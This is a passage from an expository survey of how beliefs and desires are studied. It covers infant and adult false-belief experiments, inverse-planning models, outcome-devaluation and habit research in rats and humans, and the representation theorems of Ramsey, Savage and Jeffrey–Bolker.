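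The larger problem is that several laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the finding that toddlers look ahead to the place where a mistaken person will search. Some did not find the effect even in adults, who certainly understand false beliefs, so the failures may be partly due to eye movements being a poor measure of that understanding.

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from many laboratories whose contributors include Baillargeon, reports a test of whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is and when she doesn't, which is a more basic question. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take her, so they could at least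 follow her goal. The toddlers may have understood more than their eye movements showed, and the experiment did not test false belief. Still, because such a large sample did not show that toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, the claim that infants understand false beliefs is much less secure than it looked in 2005.

### Planning in reverse

Psychologists can study how adults work out what someone believes and wants. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, then turns back and buys lunch at the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck was probably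 behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people reach such conclusions by running planning in reverse. A planner works out what to do from beliefs and desires, and an observer works back from what someone did to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a good plan. Early models of this kind assumed that the agent knew everything about his surroundings, so they could not represent false beliefs.

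In 2017, Baker and colleagues removed that assumption and modelled the student as facing a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem over time in which the agent sees only signs of the true state. The observer's inference then has three steps.

Before the student moves, the observer assigns a prior probability to each possible belief–desire pair. Baker and colleagues made these priors roughly equal.

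Next, the observer assumes that the student plans well and works out how likely his path would be under each pair. Every step takes a little effort, so he won't walk round the building without a reason. What he sees as he walks changes his beliefs, but his desires stay fixed. The model also allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × expected utility). A higher β means fewer mistakes. At 2.5, the value that best matched people's judgements in the main experiment, an action whose expected utility is one unit higher than another's is about 12 times as likely.

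Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(pair given path) = P(path given pair) × P(pair) ÷ the sum of the same product over all pairs

Here is a simplified version with four pairs and invented probabilities:

| Favourite food | Expects in the far spot | Prior | Probability of his path | Probability after seeing the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican truck | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
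| Mexican | Nothing | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese truck | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Korean | Lebanese truck | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Someone who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and someone who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the other. Someone who liked Mexican food best but expected the far spot to be empty would seldom have gone to look. Only the top row makes the whole path likely, so it gets most of the probability. The observer has inferred the belief and the desire together, which the neighbour who saw only an umbrella could not do. The student's path is more informative because it includes what he did before and after he saw the far spot.

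### How well the model matches people

Baker and colleagues showed short animations of such walks to 16 people from a participant pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 73 usable scenarios varied in the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, at the start, in each possibility for the far spot.

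The model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average desire ratings and 0.78 with the average belief ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Baker and colleagues compared it with three other models. The first assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, and the second assumed that walking took no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings from his movements towards or away from each truck.

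| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model fits the belief ratings less well than the desire ratings. Baker and colleagues point out that the belief ratings also varied more with small changes in the layout, as their model predicted. The high figure for desires needs some caution too, because the model hardly predicted differences in desire ratings between scenarios of the same type. There were seven broad types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back.

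The movement cues are a more serious rival because they predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues answer that the cue-based predictions fell into two clusters and missed the finer differences. The cues also needed separate weights for beliefs and for desires, while the full model predicted both from one account of how the student plans. Still, the belief ratings in this experiment cannot alone show that people reason about a plan instead of relying on cues.

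A second experiment separated the two explanations better. 176 people recruited online saw an agent's path but not the food carts, and had to infer where the carts were. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, that A or B might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. In one scenario, he can see the north spot from the start, walks far enough to see the west spot, and then returns to the north one without checking the east. If A had been open in the north, he would have gone straight there. If C had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. So B is in the north, and A is in the west but closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement. Across all the scenarios, the full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for movement cues.

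These correlations concern the answers people give, and Baker and colleagues state that people may reach those answers by a different procedure. For example, an observer might first settle what the student wants and then work out what he must have believed, without considering all the pairs at once.

### Attributing beliefs to puppets and triangles

The student was a triangle that moved across a screen along a path the experimenters had chosen. It had no beliefs or desires, but participants credited it with a favourite food and a mistaken belief, and did so systematically enough for a model to predict their ratings. Similarly, Wellman and colleagues found that children's answers did not depend on whether Maxi was a real person, a puppet, a doll or a drawing. People therefore use the scheme consistently, but this is not evidence that the agents they watch have separate states for how things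 are and for what they want.

The selection of scenarios also limits the food-truck study's findings. Baker and colleagues began with 78 scenarios and left out five because the path did not fit a rational agent. The correlations therefore describe only how people interpret agents who plan sensibly.

Baker and colleagues suggest that observers' assumptions may still be accurate in settings like this one, because moving through space towards food is an ancient problem and humans may well plan efficiently when they do it. Elsewhere, people may overestimate how rational others are. Baker and colleagues think this could explain why demonstrations that people violate expected utility theory are so striking.

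## Experiments on whether behaviour follows from beliefs and desires

A more direct way to find out whether beliefs and desires produce an agent's behaviour than asking observers is to change what the agent believes or wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, defend two tests of this kind, which they had proposed for animals in 1990. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food. If it presses because it wants the food and believes that pressing brings it, it should press less in either of these situations:

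- Pressing stops making a difference to whether the food arrives (the belief test).
- The rat stops wanting the food (the desire test).

Heyes and Dickinson held that nobody should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire without evidence of this sort. An action can look purposeful even if the animal has no idea what the action achieves, because evolution can fit behaviour to an animal's usual surroundings. An experimenter therefore has to put the animal in unusual surroundings to tell whether it is acting on a belief and a desire.

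### Changing what an action achieves

In *Controlling one's world* (2021), marmosets learned two actions that earned two different juices. On some days the experimenters also gave them one of the juices for free. The marmosets cut back on an action more when the free juice was the kind it earned than when it was the other kind. This comparison matters because free juice of either kind might make a marmoset less thirsty, but only the matching kind meant that the action made little difference to whether the marmoset got that juice.

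Pigeons do much worse on a harsher version of the test. A pigeon will peck at a small visual signal that regularly comes before food, although the pecking does nothing. Heyes and Dickinson describe a procedure in which each peck cancels the food. As the pigeon pecks, the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies away. Food then follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

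Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this position might still hold a sensible belief. Chicks in a similar experiment reached their food about 30% of the time, which could be enough to sustain the belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon gets its food when it *doesn't* peck, and that this success starts it pecking again. A belief that pecking brings food could not come from those trials. The bird is better described as drawn to any signal for food, whatever its approach achieves. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian response.

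### Changing what the outcome is worth

The standard form of the desire test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then made the experimental group averse to the earned food and the control group averse to the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

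The rats had learned in one situation that the lever gave a certain food, and in another that this food was bad. Nothing unpleasant had ever followed a press, and the test delivered no food, so they could not have learned directly that the lever now led to something they disliked. They had to combine the two pieces of learning. A rat with only a learned tendency to press when it saw the lever would have pressed as before. The control group rules out the simpler explanation that an aversion to any food puts rats off pressing, since a later test confirmed that that group's aversion was about as strong.

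However, a rat can fail the desire test even if its behaviour depends on desire. Hungry rats that are made thirsty work harder for sugar solution only if they have already drunk it while thirsty, so an experimenter who saw no change in their behaviour could wrongly conclude that no desire was involved. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a similar pattern with illness. In several earlier experiments, rats that had fallen ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. It seems a rat has to discover that it no longer likes the sugar before its desire for it changes.

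Robert Rescorla had found that devaluation had an effect even without a second taste, and Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to get sugar solution by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Half the rats were given an injection to make them ill straight after they drank the solution, and the other half were given it six hours later, too late for them to connect it with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action less than the other rats but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues concluded that a Pavlovian process influences the action nearest the food. An action can therefore pass the desire test without resting on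 a belief about what it achieves, so an experimenter needs both tests.

### Losing one and keeping the other

If the belief and the desire are separate states, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other working. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a part of rats' brains that deals with taste. These rats learned to press levers and pull chains as readily as other rats, but devaluing the food had less effect on them. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, an experiment from 1998 had already found that such damage impairs performance on the desire test but not on the belief test.

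The opposite pattern appears in *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* (2014), which explicitly treats the two tests as measures of belief and desire. Some rats received the drug MK-801 around a session that revived their memory of a well-learned action. Afterwards, these rats remained sensitive to the value of the food but became less sensitive to whether the action produced it.

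Together these results come close to providing evidence that one state can change while the other stays the same, which the philosophical arguments could not provide. The second result is weaker because Pavlovian responses are also sensitive to the value of food. The drugged rats may have had only an attraction to the place where food arrived, without a working belief–desire pair.

### Habits in rats

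Rats that pass the desire test after moderate training can fail it after much more training. They keep pressing for a food that they would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit, and they call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on a belief about the outcome and a desire for it.

The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual* explain habits with a principle from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. When a reward follows an action, it strengthens a link between the surroundings and the action, so that the same surroundings prompt the action again. The link contains no information about the reward, so an overtrained rat, like the lodger with the umbrella card, cannot adjust when a value changes.

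The amount of training doesn't fully determine whether a rat's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence*, reports that rats trained for 60 days on a sequence of actions were as goal-directed on an overall measure as rats trained for 20, although the sequence had become automatic. The type of action can also matter. In one experiment, rats that had each been overtrained on both pressing a lever and pulling a chain kept pressing the lever for a food they no longer wanted, but pulled the chain less.

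### The search for habits in people

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to create human habits in a laboratory. The first apparent success came in 2009, when Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, about half of them for one day and the rest for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The people who had trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack.

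de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, all of which failed. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and watched whether the students still pressed the pedal for it. Longer practice did not make them more likely to.

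Two of the other attempts copied the snack experiment closely. In the first, people who trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times on average, and those who trained for three days about 8,600 times. In the second, which had 51 participants, the averages were about 2,100 and 11,400. Both groups in both experiments favoured the snack they still wanted, and extra training had no detectable effect on this preference. The results were nearly four times as likely if extra training had no effect as if it had one. The second experiment added a test under time pressure, in which each picture appeared 27 times for less than a second. People pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

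The people who had trained longer agreed more strongly that they pressed without having to remember consciously. If they were right about themselves, an action can become automatic and still depend on wanting the outcome.

de Wit and colleagues mention one difference that might explain the conflict. They told participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, while Tricomi's team gave this instruction only on the first day. Perhaps the reminders kept people thinking about what they wanted. But the difference also casts doubt on the original result, because Tricomi's one-day group had heard the instruction on the day of the test and the three-day group had heard it two days earlier.

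More recent work has not settled the matter. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), participants trained outside the laboratory, in a game on a mobile app. The paper reports that longer training produced habits, yet the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the belief test did not reveal habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, since someone who has eaten a bowl of sweets and keeps pressing for more may still want some.

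These results don't show that people have no habits, since three days of pressing keys is very little repetition compared with years of locking the same front door. But the experimental evidence that repetition makes behaviour insensitive to desire is much weaker for humans than for rats.

### Planning ahead or repeating what paid

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested why an animal might have both kinds of control. An agent can plan by using a world model to predict the effects of its actions and working out how good those effects would be. This is flexible but takes time and memory. It can instead store a single value for each action and raise or lower it according to the rewards that follow. This is fast, but the stored value goes out of date when circumstances change.

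A stored value combines a belief about how likely an action is to produce an outcome with a desire for that outcome, which the belief–desire scheme keeps separate. A lever that always gives a food worth 4 and a lever that gives a food worth 8 half the time both end up with a value of 4. An agent that has kept only the 4 cannot tell which lever it has. If the food becomes worthless, the agent cannot infer that the lever is worthless too, and must keep pressing until the stored value falls.

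*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw et al., 2011) introduced a two-step task to separate these methods in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols. The left symbol leads to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. She then picks one option from that pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

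Trials in which something unlikely happens help distinguish planning from repeating whatever paid. Suppose a participant chooses the left symbol, reaches the blue pair by the rarer route, and wins. If she repeats whatever paid, she will choose left again. If she plans, she will try to reach the blue pair again by switching to the right symbol, which leads there 70% of the time instead of 30%. Participants' choices showed a mixture of the two patterns, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people use both methods.

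That conclusion is now less secure. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants fuller instructions and found that they mostly planned, with little or no sign of simply repeating rewarded choices. They also showed that someone who always plans, but misunderstands the task, can appear to mix planning with repetition. It is also unclear whether repeating rewarded choices in this task is a habit. In an exploratory analysis, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* found that people who relied more on stored values were more goal-directed when an outcome lost its value, while the tendency to plan was related to neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour.

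### What people say they believe and what they choose

People, unlike rats, can tell economists their beliefs. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games in which two players each chose one of three options without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs depended on both choices. The participants also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker could then calculate the best reply, which is the option with the highest expected payoff given those stated beliefs.

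On average, people chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in only a little over half of the games. Picking at random would have done so in a third. Pedro Rey-Biel (2009) found a rate of about two thirds in another set of games with three options each, so the rate depends partly on the games.

One explanation is that people choose noisily. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) model this by separating an agent's internal decision, which follows from its beliefs and values, from the action an observer sees. With some probability, the action departs from the decision. A player might work out the right option and then slip, or lose concentration. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in both the choices and the stated beliefs, and they still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs underlay both.

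Poor measurement could also be responsible. People may have had no precise expectations until asked, or may have been unable to put their expectations into numbers. Asking had little effect on how they played, so the question did not distort their choices, but this also fits the possibility that people formed a belief in order to answer and then did not use it. The calculation of a best reply also assumes that players want only to make as much money as they can. A player who dislikes risk, or cares what her opponent earns, may act sensibly on her stated belief and still seem to ignore it.

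Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker favour the view that people see the game differently in the two tasks. The players seemed to think harder about what the opponent stood to gain when they stated beliefs than when they chose for themselves. This fits Davidson's point that someone can have a want and a belief and never put them together. The players' failure is more modest than a rat's habit, because they may have acted on some belief, though not the one they reported.

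### When wanting something affects what people believe

The umbrella calculation treats the chance of rain and the value of staying dry as independent, but a person's desires can shift her beliefs. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

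When participants learned their role before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists predicted awards about $18,500 higher than the drivers did, although both had read the same documents, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role after reading the evidence, the gap was about $7,000, and only 6% of the pairs failed to settle. Members of the same team had found a similar gap in earlier experiments with other students. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found a comparable effect in a different setting. Across five experiments, their 1,714 participants were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money.

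In the lawsuit experiment, a desire had much more effect on people who were still weighing the evidence than on people who had already read it, so it seems to have changed how they interpreted what they read. This is compatible with belief and desire being separate states, with desires influencing how beliefs form. But experimenters who change a desire cannot safely assume that the belief is unchanged. This influence also differs from the kind in theories where beliefs *rationally* depend on desires, since these participants gave up accuracy, and some of their bonus, by believing what suited them.

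### Choices that don't reveal a desire

The rat that pulls a chain only while it wants the food, but presses a lever whether it wants the food or not, is a problem for any attempt to define desires by choices. The lecture slides *We Need a Shared Understanding* argue that decision theory can't say what beliefs and desires are, because there are two kinds of control. A theorist who inferred the rat's desires from its lever pressing would conclude that it wants the food, but if she offered it the food in a bowl, she would conclude that it doesn't.

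A decision theorist could reply that the theory covers only goal-directed actions, and that a habitual lever press should not count as evidence of what the rat prefers. But to find out whether the press is a habit, the experimenter has to make the rat stop wanting the food and see whether it keeps pressing. This requires some other evidence of what the rat wants, such as whether it eats.

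## Deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences

A rat that presses a lever out of habit does not show what it wants by pressing it. But suppose an agent has no habits and always chooses what it prefers. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which state that if such an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities on which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Under some of these theorems, only one set of credences fits the agent's preferences.

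Representation theorems are the most direct attempt to derive the division between beliefs and desires, because they start from a single ranking of options and end with two separate functions, one for probability and one for utility. They would also help the neighbour, who could not tell what the woman believed and wanted from a single choice about an umbrella. A representation theorem uses her preferences among an enormous range of options, most of which she will never face. If the theorems prove what they seem to, an interpreter could work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his choices, without Lewis's principle of charity.

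### From a ranking to a scale

The simplest theorem needs two axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. We can then number a finite list of options so that she prefers the ones with higher numbers. But any numbers in the right order will do, so they don't measure how much she prefers one option to another.

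The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum. He will swap his apple for a pear and the pear for a plum, and then pay a penny to swap the plum for an apple. He now has what he started with, minus a penny, and his preferences would lead him to make the same trades again. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that competition may eliminate agents like this.

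Completeness is harder to defend. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think rationality constrains the judgements a person has but doesn't require her to have one about everything.

Lotteries let us measure how strong a preference is. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery as much as Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone who satisfies two further axioms. Under continuity, some lottery between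 the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

This theorem derives desires but not beliefs, because the chances in the lotteries are given. The woman with the umbrella hasn't been told the chance of rain, so her beliefs would have to be derived too.

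### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a way to derive both in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he first found a proposition that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false, used it to measure her utilities, and then derived her credences from those utilities.

The proposition has to be one whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Suppose the woman doesn't care whether the next bus has an odd number. She prefers cake to toast, but she is indifferent between these two bets:

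- cake if the number is odd, toast if it is even
- toast if the number is odd, cake if it is even

If p is her credence that the number is odd, the bets have equal expected utility only if

p × u(cake) + (1 − p) × u(toast) = p × u(toast) + (1 − p) × u(cake)

This simplifies to (2p − 1) × (u(cake) − u(toast)) = 0. She isn't indifferent between cake and toast, so p must be 1/2.

The bus now works like a fair coin. Ramsey can assign a utility of 10 to a dry walk without the umbrella and 0 to a soaking. If she likes some outcome exactly as much as a bet that gives her the dry walk on an odd number and the soaking on an even one, that outcome has a utility of 5. An outcome halfway between this one and the dry walk has a utility of 7.5. By repeating this, Ramsey could get as close as he liked to 8, the utility she assigns to carrying the umbrella.

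We can use these utilities to work out her credence in rain. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble that gives her the dry walk (utility 10) if it stays dry and the soaking (utility 0) if it rains. If she likes this gamble exactly as much as an outcome with a utility of 7, her credence in rain is (10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.3.

Ramsey's method assumes that she maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that he also assumed that a person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Without this second assumption, her indifference between the two bets shows only that she finds odd and even equally likely, and her credence in each might be 0.4. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott objects to the reliance on ethically neutral propositions and offers a theorem that does without them.

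Ramsey soon stopped interpreting these numbers psychologically. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage published a complete theorem in 1954. It uses acts, states and outcomes, as the umbrella calculation did, and the agent ranks only the acts. Savage's main axioms are these:

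- She can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it on the supposition that any particular event she thinks possible has occurred.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
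- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part would not reverse her preference.

These axioms let us derive credences from preferences between bets. If the woman would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely. If she is indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and holding 30 of the 100 tickets in a fair lottery for the same prize, her credence in rain is 0.3.

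Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over events, and a utility function over outcomes, such that she prefers one act to another if and only if the first has the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Not all the axioms are requirements of rationality. One of Savage's axioms requires an agent to divide events, such as the weather, into ever finer parts. Failing to do so isn't irrational, and Savage needed the axiom mainly to make the mathematics work. Fishburn emphasises this interplay between realistic decision problems and the structural axioms that mathematicians need in *Subjective Expected Utility*, his review of theories up to 1980.

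Savage's premises also contain part of the conclusion. The agent starts with a single ranking, but Savage has already separated what she is uncertain about from what she cares about.

### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Savage's credences are unique only because he gives each outcome the same utility in every state. Suppose the woman thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. Multiply her credence in rain by 1.5 and her credence in dry weather by 0.5, and divide the utilities in each state by the same factors:

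| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original credences** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Changed credences** | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Carry the umbrella | 5.33 | 16 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The changes cancel out, since 0.75 × 5.33 equals 0.5 × 8 after rounding. This happens for every act she could consider, so her preferences stay the same while her credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Savage's axioms constrain only preferences, so they can't rule out the changed credences. They guarantee that some description with constant utilities fits her, but not that this description is the true one.

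This matters because the value of many things depends on the state. Imagine a man who expects his operation to succeed but would rather win £1,000 if it fails than if it succeeds, because he would need the money more if he couldn't work. On Savage's reading, he still counts as thinking it will probably fail. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems misdescribe agents like this, and that people are arguably among them.

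Savage could answer that "£1,000" is an incomplete description of the outcome, and that "£1,000 while unable to work" has the same utility in every state. But his theory also requires the man to rank acts that pair every outcome with every state, including an act that leaves him unable to work because the operation failed, in the state where the operation succeeds. Later theorists need fewer of these strange acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu (2018) obtained essentially Savage's result using only two acts that have the same outcome in every state. Reducing the number of strange acts makes the theory more realistic, but it doesn't show that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

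A complete list of the woman's preferences, like the single umbrella, shows the neighbour only the product of a credence and a difference in utility for each state. The neighbour still needs separate evidence of her credence, such as the forecast.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, all three are propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true:

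desirability(X) = the sum, over all the ways X could be true, of credence(way given X) × desirability(way)

This theory avoids some of Savage's problems. It can handle the student deciding whether to study, because his credence in passing can depend on whether he studies. The man awaiting his operation no longer has to rank impossible combinations, and the value he places on money can depend on how the operation goes.

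The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Under one of its main axioms, if two propositions can't both be true and the agent prefers one to the other, then news that one or the other is true ranks between them. Another axiom ensures that a test of equal likelihood gives consistent results. The test takes two equally welcome propositions and a third that is incompatible with both and differs from them in value. The two are equally likely if news that the first or the third is true is as welcome as news that the second or the third is true. The axiom requires the result to be the same for every third proposition of this kind. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always divide a possibility into smaller ones.

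Under these conditions the agent's preferences fit Jeffrey's formula, but they generally fit it with many different credences. Take a woman who is waiting for news about work. She may get a new job, stay where she is, or lose the job she has. Suppose her credences in these are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their desirabilities are 1, 0 and −2. Another woman has credences of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and desirabilities of 0.8, 0 and −4. They rank every proposition about their prospects identically:

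| News | Desirability if credence in dismissal is 0.25 | Desirability if credence in dismissal is 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| New job | 1 | 0.8 |
| New job or no change | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| New job or dismissal | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| No change or dismissal | −1 | −1.33 |
| Dismissal | −2 | −4 |

The numbers come from multiplying each original credence by 1 + 0.25 × desirability and dividing the desirability by the same factor. This raises the credences of good news, lowers those of bad news, and adjusts the desirabilities to compensate. The method also works with more than three possibilities, even when she can divide them without end.

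One woman thinks dismissal is as likely as no change, and the other thinks it is half as likely, so they disagree about more than a choice of scale. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, confirm that an agent's preferences in this theory need not even determine which of two propositions the agent thinks more probable. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius therefore doesn't fit this case, because whichever of two days is warmer in Fahrenheit is also warmer in Celsius.

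Added assumptions can restore uniqueness. One of two mentioned in a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a discussion of Savage and Jeffrey, is that desirability has no upper or lower limit. In the example, the factor 1 + 0.25 × desirability is negative for anything with a desirability below −4, and no credence can be negative. Replacing 0.25 with a smaller positive number only moves the problem further down the scale, and a negative number makes the factor negative for very good news. With no limit in either direction, the only number that works is 0, which leaves the credences unchanged. But this assumption requires that, for any bad news, the agent consider some other possible news worse, and it is hard to see why acting well should require that.

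The other assumption is that the agent judges which propositions are more likely. If the woman says that dismissal and no change are equally likely, her credences in them cannot be 0.125 and 0.25. On a suitably rich set of propositions, a complete ranking by likelihood fixes every credence. But to judge one thing more likely than another is already to have a belief, so the theorem then turns comparative beliefs into numbers and no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone.

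The comment in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats the lack of uniqueness as a form of imprecision built into the theory. On this view, the woman has no exact credence in dismissal. That may be true of some people, but someone who has just worked out the odds from her firm's records could have an exact credence and the same preferences.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

If utilities are constant and every axiom holds, the theorem shows that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences when she maximises expected utility. It does not show that her beliefs are probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that other degrees of belief fit the same preferences if she follows another rule.

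Suppose the woman's degree of belief in rain is 0.09 and her degree of belief in dry weather is 0.49. These don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. When she decides, she weights each utility by the square root of the degree of belief. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility with credences of 0.3 and 0.7. Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme example, in which the degree of belief is −1 for an impossible proposition and 0 for a proposition as likely as not, and has no upper limit.

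Zynda concluded that the only real part of these descriptions is what they all share, the agent's ranking of propositions by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg object that there would then be no fact about whether she thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or whether she is more confident of rain than her sister is. Such facts seem to explain, for example, why a person hesitates when two bets look almost equally good.

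They also object that the theorem assigns beliefs and desires to an agent but cannot show that the agent has them. They imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of Moriarty but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how, yet he still prefers and chooses what keeps her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

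An interpretivist would deny that this story makes sense, because if Holmes is disposed to protect Adler in every situation, nothing makes it true that he wants to harm her. For the interpretivist, the woman with the square roots likewise just has a credence of 0.3, described in an unnatural notation. *Notes to Decision Theory* offers the less radical defence that maximising expected utility may be the best explanation of preferences like hers.

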